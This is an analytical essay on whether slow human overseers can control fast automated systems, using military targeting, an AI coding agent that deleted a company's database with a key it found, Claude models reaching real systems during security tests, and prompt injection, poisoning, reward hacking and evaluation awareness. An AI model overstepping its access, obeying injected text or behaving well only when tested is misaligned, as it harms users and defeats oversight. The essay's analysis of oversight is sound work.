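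Counts of the dead differ. Burak Oktenli's commentary for RUSI gives at least 156. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gives at least 165, and *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives at least 168. A letter of 13 July from 25 US senators, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, gives at least 175, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report that Egypt Independent republished. Because 168 is a total in one account and the number of children in another, someone may have miscopied it.

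The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating them went up between 2013 and 2016. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* (2026) reports the US military inquiry's preliminary finding that Central Command officers had generated the strike coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, in which the building was still part of the base.

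Officials quickly denied that AI was to blame. Those who spoke to The New York Times (2026) blamed the strike on a common human error in wartime. The Washington Post (2026) reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) interviewed former officers and others who also blamed people. Most of these sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to protect a program they liked. Still, their account fits the evidence, because the entry was wrong years before Maven became central to American targeting. An article in Lawfare also faults the Defense Department's conduct, whether or not officers used AI.

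People had much longer than the average of 86 seconds per target to catch the mistake. The base was a fixed target, and the senators note that the administration spent weeks planning the war. They also cite press reports that an analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a program that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Others looked at the site several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

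Just before the war, there was a last chance to act on warnings in the targeting system that some of the intelligence was old. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) cites two of CNN's sources, who said that senior commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts couldn't update everything before the first strikes.

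If CNN's sources are right, hurry contributed, but it came from commanders who had a date to meet, and a faster computer would not have changed that date. The checking they skipped was modest. In one 40-hour week, twenty-five analysts could have spent an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets. The school had its own website, so an hour would probably have been enough for anyone who looked outside the database to identify it.

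Maven may also have mattered because faster targeting leaves less time to learn from errors. Suppose one entry in 1,000 is out of date in this way. A force that strikes 50 targets a day would hit such a site about once every 20 days, and might learn from the first disaster before the second. A force that strikes 1,000 a day would hit about one a day, and would hit the second before any investigator had visited the first. Hudson complains that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave harm to civilians, which is when the military could learn the most from a pause.

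Investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April, but the final report has been delayed. An official told CNN that the delay was due to a need to look further into failures that went back years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in early July, more than 120 days after the strike, that the administration had neither accepted blame directly nor formally released any findings. The senators demanded the full text by 20 July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon meant to hold it back until after the November elections. Everything known about the ignored warnings therefore comes from leaks, and the full report could change this account.

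Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions involving AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Minab case supports their point, although the reason has less to do with AI than the hearing's subject suggests. People drew up the list, saw the warnings and approved the strikes, and none of them had to resolve the doubt first. Human Rights Watch made a similar point in legal terms in March, when it called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

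### The strikes of June 2025

Oktenli compares Minab with an earlier American operation. On the night of 21 June 2025, seven B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran while others flew west over the Pacific as a decoy. In about 25 minutes, the American force dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired Tomahawks at a third site, Isfahan. No Iranian fighters took off. Planners had spent years settling the target, the weapon and the number of bombs, and the lead pilot over Fordow chose none of them. Engineers had designed and tested the bomb for buried targets.

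The crews had almost no time to deliberate, but they didn't need any. Oktenli argues that the 2026 campaign went wrong because its pace eliminated the time in which people would have checked the data.

The comparison is weak evidence because, as Oktenli admits, the earlier task was far easier. A school was unlikely to open in a uranium plant inside a mountain, and the 2026 target list was hundreds of times longer. The earlier success therefore doesn't show that the same method would have worked in 2026.

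His claim that no step forced anyone to question the old data also needs adjusting. If CNN's sources are right, the system did prompt people to question the data, but commanders were free to carry on without an answer. His own example of an older error shows a similar weakness. In 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American planners bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because their maps and databases had the wrong building at that address. They had no AI and had days to think about a single target, but their check also failed because it had no power to stop the strike.

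### Somalia before and after Maven

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tried to measure the effect of AI targeting over many strikes in Somalia. The US military brought Maven's image recognition to its base there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after, using records from Airwars, a group that counts civilian casualties from reports of air strikes. The results are in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

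| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect the rise in that average to 0.52. That increase is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in four.

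A bigger problem with the before-and-after method is that other things changed too. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. Looser rules would lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths with or without AI. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, so nobody can compare strikes made with and without it, and the records don't show how long an officer spent on each. Somalia may also be a poor guide to other wars, since the man in charge of integrating Maven there called it "more of a free-for-all".

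The Intercept published the same study under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the AI caused the deaths, which Shabibi doesn't claim. He claims there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and his figures support that. They are a fair rebuttal to the claim that AI had already made American strikes more precise.

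His opening example shows more about review than the totals do. In October 2019 American special forces raided the hiding place of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven picked out a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The helicopter attack killed two men and severed an arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, the software was right that a vehicle was there. During the raid, with most of the surveillance pointed elsewhere, the commander had to judge who was in it.

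### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, described how a coding agent had deleted his company's database. The agent, running in the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which took one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent used an access key it had found in an unrelated file.

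Nine seconds after the agent acted, the live database and its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume, were gone. The newest separate copy was three months old. Crane's staff spent the following days helping customers piece together their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data, but nobody at PocketOS could have reversed the deletion.

The deletion happened too fast for anyone watching to stop it. But a pause before the command would have had almost no downside, and review would have been easy because nothing Crane had asked for required a deletion. Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands, so Crane might have approved this one too. If Railway had kept deleted volumes for a few days, he would also have had time to react after the mistake.

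### Which errors more time would have caught

Extra time catches an error only if the reviewer can find evidence that contradicts the machine and can stop the action. In the database case, the evidence was in the request itself, and a few seconds' attention would have found it. In the Tornado case, a call would have revealed it. In the school case, it was on a public website, but the people who had doubts couldn't delay the strike. In the F-18 case and the Flash Crash, however, people had made the mistake when setting up the system, and by the time there was anything to review, it was too late.

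As a rough estimate, suppose an hour's work on each target had an even chance of identifying the school. About 170 people died, so the checks would have saved 85 lives on average. Checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken about 12 hours of work per life saved. Counting only the day of the disaster understates the work, so a fairer estimate includes all 13,500 strikes, which comes to about 160 hours per life. This assumes the checks would have found no other mistake in the whole campaign, and the figure could be lower if they had.

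On the Gravely, no human review could have finished before the missile reached the ship, so the crew had to do any checking when they switched the gun on.

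## Is overseeing an AI a contest of speed?

The claim that the shorter cycle wins is about two opponents. When the Gravely's crew switched on the Phalanx, the gun's cycle was far shorter than theirs, but their opponent was the missile. Applying the claim to oversight treats the operator and her own machine as opponents, so a person who can't keep up with an AI seems to have already lost control of it.

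A pilot in a dogfight exploits his opponent's delay. While the opponent is still working out his last move, he makes another, chosen to confuse. A faulty agent that takes 240 actions before somebody stops it can do a lot of damage, but it doesn't choose those actions to confuse its overseer. The damage is more like that from a burst pipe. Rather than practising their reactions, householders prepare for burst pipes by fitting a valve and making sure they know where it is.

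An overseer can also set rules for an AI in advance, which a fighter pilot like Boyd could not do for an opponent. Before its agent starts, a company can decide which files the agent may open, how many actions it may take per minute and what will make it stop.

### A slow controller in charge of a fast one

Engineers routinely put slow controllers in charge of fast ones. In cascade control, an outer controller sets the target for a faster inner controller. An autopilot that holds an aircraft's height works roughly this way. The pilot dials in a height, and the outer loop sets a rate of climb that increases with the gap between that height and the actual one. The inner loop adjusts the tail surfaces many times a second until the aircraft climbs at that rate.

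Let H be the chosen height, h the actual height, v the actual rate of climb and u the rate that the outer loop sets. In the simplest version,

u = a (H − h)

rate of change of v = b (u − v)

Here a and b are how quickly the outer and inner loops correct their errors. Combining the two equations shows that an aircraft starting in level flight reaches H without overshooting only if

b ≥ 4a

If an aircraft starts 1,000 feet too low and the two loops are equally fast, it overshoots by about 160 feet, then swings above and below the chosen height until it settles. The overshoot disappears if the inner loop is at least four times as fast as the outer loop. When the inner loop is too slow, the outer loop keeps adjusting for errors that the inner loop is still correcting. The outer loop therefore controls the aircraft better when the inner loop is much faster, at least until the inner loop is so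 fast that it reacts to sensor noise.

The pilot is an even slower controller, since she may touch the dial once in twenty minutes. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called this kind of work supervisory control. In the 1960s he and William Ferrell studied how people on Earth could operate a robot arm on the Moon, when a radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to get there and back. Operators who steered such an arm directly would move it a little, wait to see the result, and move it again. Sheridan and Ferrell proposed sending the arm a goal instead and letting a computer near it make the quick corrections. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Only monitoring and intervening depend much on how fast the supervisor reacts.

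The comparison with AI is imperfect because an autopilot can't reinterpret a rate of climb, which is a single number, whereas an agent told to "tidy up the storage" can pursue that goal in ways its owner never thought of. Cascade control proves that a slow controller can govern a fast one, but whether a particular overseer does so depends on conditions that a pilot usually takes for granted.

### What the slow controller needs

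A pilot can look away for a minute because the autopilot can't do much in a minute. If it can climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet a minute and she checks every minute, the aircraft is never more than 1,500 feet from the altitude she last saw. A shop can similarly limit an agent that pays refunds to $5,000 a day. An agent a thousand times as fast would reach the limit sooner, but the shop could still lose no more than $5,000 a day.

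Overseers are sometimes wrong about what the bounds are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July 2026. In August it found a fourth case, from January, among transcripts that the search had missed. A person watching that test live might not have stopped it. If she also believed that the network was simulated, she would have thought the model was attacking a simulated target, as it was supposed to.

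Other tests left out the bound on purpose. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default, which will probably do more to prevent such incidents than a tester with quicker reactions could.

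An overseer also needs accurate signals. In 1996 an Aeroperú airliner took off from Lima at night with tape over the ports that measure outside air pressure, because a worker had forgotten to remove it after cleaning. The altimeters were wrong, so the crew sensibly asked the air traffic controller for their height. He read them a figure from his screen, but it came from the aircraft's own instruments, which relied on the same blocked ports. They flew into the sea while the displays still showed thousands of feet.

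Finally, the stop mechanism has to work. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. A stop button inside an agent's own program is less dependable, since the program may hang or have already passed work to other agents. Cancelling the agent's access keys from outside stops everything that relies on those keys, but it can't undo an email already sent.

### When an attacker supplies the input

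In one common situation there is a contest, but the opponent is an outside attacker. An AI agent repeats Boyd's four steps continually, and the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) that an attacker can get in at every one.

Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An attacker can interfere with the observe step by hiding a line in an invoice that says the supplier's bank account has changed and tells the agent to use the new one. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's document as one stream of text, and may mistake one for the other. Attackers can also fool other kinds of AI at this step, for example with a sticker that a camera system misreads.

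An attack on the orient step can begin months earlier. The attacker puts instructions on web pages that are easy to collect and waits for a developer to train a model on them. The model then behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears. An attacker can also corrupt the conversation history that an agent carries from one task to the next, so one trick affects later tasks.

At the decide step, the attacker tampers with fine-tuning, the extra training that prepares a model for a particular job, so that the model prefers sources the attacker controls. Schneier and Raghavan also list two problems at this step that don't require an attacker. One is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. The other is objectives that differ from what people intended.

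At the act step, the tool may not match its description. An agent can read that a tool will "Submit SQL query", which means looking something up in a database, but it can't verify that the tool won't also send a copy of the database to somebody else.

Schneier and Raghavan conclude that a faster loop doesn't help someone whose adversary controls its inputs and outputs. Speed can even hurt, because it leaves less time for checking: "Millisecond decisions result in millisecond compromises." For Boyd's pilots, being inside an adversary's loop meant being faster. Schneier and Raghavan regard this kind of control as a new meaning of the phrase, though the idea isn't very new, since the Allies did much the same to the Germans with an invented army before Normandy.

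They also propose a trilemma, in which an agent can have only two of three properties at once: speed, intelligence and security. That is too strict if applied to the whole agent. Suppose the payment agent handles 1,000 invoices a day and five of them change a supplier's bank details. The firm can let the agent process the other 995 at full speed and have an employee phone those five suppliers, using the numbers already on file. At five minutes a call, this takes 25 minutes a day. The calls also give the firm information that the attacker's invoice can't alter.

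Some of the essay's pessimism is out of date. Current models can recognise a suspicious web address, though the essay claims that a person sees one where an AI sees only valid syntax. A second model can also clearly help as a check, as Anthropic's automatic check did in the test with paid testers. The essay dismisses this approach because it doubles what an attacker can aim at, and that test didn't involve an attacker trying to fool the checker. If two checks each independently miss one attack in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both, but an attacker who finds a single text that fools both gets past them every time.

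### When rival machines set the pace

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook on fruit flies. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that, about once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program then set its price at about 1.27 times that new price. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. The higher price reached $23.7 million before somebody stepped in.

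Neither program was fast, and a weekly check would have caught the problem. Neither seller controlled the other's program, which kept responding to their own, but either could have stopped the spiral alone, at no cost, by setting a maximum price.

A maximum is a disadvantage when a rival can exploit it. If the town's gun stops after thirty shots, an enemy who knows this will send thirty-one drones. The tempo argument's prediction that rivals will not wait matters here, as it does in the fear of a flash war. Both commanders may want a slower exchange, but neither can achieve one by slowing only her own machine.

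An autopilot copes with gusts of wind partly because the gusts don't respond to it, whereas enemy drones do respond to a commander's defenses. Her settings therefore work only while the enemy behaves roughly as she expected when she chose them. If the enemy's engineers change the drones once a week and she reviews the settings every evening, she can govern a gun that fires far faster than she can read. If the drones' software develops new tactics during a raid, her settings may be out of date within minutes.

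She is then in a race, but against the enemy's software, and the delay is in revising the rules. Removing the operator who approves each shot doesn't shorten that delay. Letting the gun revise its own rules would, but then she would no longer set them. So in this case people do have to choose between speed and control, and which matters more depends on how much harm mistakes do and how quickly people notice them.

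### Two loops on the same side

Leslie Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* starts from cooperation between humans and machines. Blaha, who worked at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wanted soldiers to be able to reason about machines as teammates. She gives the machine its own OODA loop, modelled on Boyd's. In its orientation stage, the chip's architecture replaces genetic heritage, the operating system replaces cultural traditions, and stored data and trained algorithms replace previous experience.

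Blaha describes two ways to join the loops. In one, the concurrent arrangement, person and machine work in parallel and exchange messages when they can. A drone in contested airspace might go without radio contact for some time and report when it returns. Its report is then one of many things its operator observes. Either may have to wait for the other, but they can also do separate work.

In the integrated arrangement, the person and the machine each observe the other's actions. Blaha thinks this suits satellite control and cyber security, where a person has no direct view of events and sees only what the machine displays. She therefore wants the machine to show its decisions as well as its actions, with enough explanation for the person to know how far to rely on it. If the person or the machine is missing, as when operators change shifts, the loop breaks. The machine may keep running,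 but it won't receive information that only a person could give it.

Blaha would also build models of people into the machine, so that it can predict what its user is about to do or needs to know. A fighter jet could detect that its pilot was running short of oxygen, for example. Designers can't do the reverse and program a person to reason like a machine. Blaha therefore argues that designers may share the blame for out-of-the-loop errors, which people usually attribute to an inattentive operator. The designer may have failed to make the machine give the operator the information they needed.

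Blaha offers a way of thinking about design and reports no experiment, so her paper can't show that such teams work well. But it describes a relationship in which the faster party's speed helps the slower one, because they share a goal and try to keep each other informed. Her integrated arrangement depends entirely on the machine displaying truthful information.

### When the system works against its overseer

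The same arrangement would be dangerous if the machine had a different goal from its operator. It would supply everything she saw and use its model of her to predict what she was likely to notice. It could then get inside her loop in Boyd's full sense by shaping her orientation, without needing to be fast.

This also weakens the tests that work on simpler machines. The town's computer can't tell the commander's decoys from the enemy's, but an AI agent might recognise that an engineer had planted a dangerous request, and behave well for that reason. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one ordinary task in a hundred, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. It will fail only one test in a thousand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than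 the company believes.

Checks that don't rely on the system's own reports help more. A bank statement shows what the payment agent paid, whatever the agent reported. Such records are harder to use at scale. After the fourth hacking incident, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At a minute each, one person would have needed more than 75 working years to review them. Claude's review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, which is some evidence that it works. But it depended on one Claude model reporting honestly on others, which would be in doubt if models were working against their overseers.

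Anthropic thinks this is unlikely at present. It argues in its risk report that its models probably have no strong ability to act covertly, and that a severe, hidden fault in their aims across all situations is "very unlikely". If such a fault existed, though, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic put the overall risk at "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

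Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but unlike Anthropic, they credited the models' limited capabilities more than its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

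Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Their conclusion is about catastrophe, so it does not rule out models sometimes misleading people with less serious results. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a study that concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without the company's permission. Starting such a deployment is much easier than keeping it hidden or doing great harm with it, so the two findings are compatible.

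If limited capability is the main protection, it is one that no overseer chose and that AI companies are working hard to remove. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
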